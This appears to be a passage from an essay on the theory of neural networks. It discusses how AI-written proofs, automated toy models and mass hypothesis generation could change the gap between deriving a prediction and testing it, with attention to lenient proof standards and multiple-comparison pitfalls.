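The lags in the table come from a period when people did most of the research, and AI systems could shorten future lags. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before we do, which would make human work on theory pointless. They answer that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI than from AI working alone. They also argue that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. The claim about breakthroughs is a forecast, and rapid progress in AI could prove it wrong. The argument about oversight seems stronger, because it holds even if AI systems do most of the research.

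AI systems that write proofs reduce the work of deriving results. A proof-checking program can confirm that each step follows, so a person doesn't have to read hundreds of pages to trust the result. But the program can't check whether the assumptions describe a real network. The theorem about the small ReLU classifier would be equally valid if no ordinary network started near the values it requires. An AI system could prove many theorems of this kind by varying the loss, the architecture and the starting values, and each would meet the lenient standard.

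Toy models should also take less work to produce, since an AI system can design and train thousands of small networks. Automated ablations would speed up the search for mechanisms. The slow part may then be finding an experiment that can distinguish between the competing mechanisms.

An AI system can derive a prediction from a theory in minutes, but testing it on a large model often still takes the computing time needed to train one, perhaps several times over to allow for different random seeds. The lenient lag could therefore shrink towards zero while the strict lag falls much less. Anyone measuring progress by the first derivation would report a dramatic acceleration.

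When hypotheses are easy to generate, a single successful test is also less convincing. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 false explanations, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. About five will pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. If a paper reported only an explanation that passed, the result would look like a successful prediction. Readers would need to know how many explanations the system had tried, and the reported explanation would have to pass a new test that played no part in choosing it.
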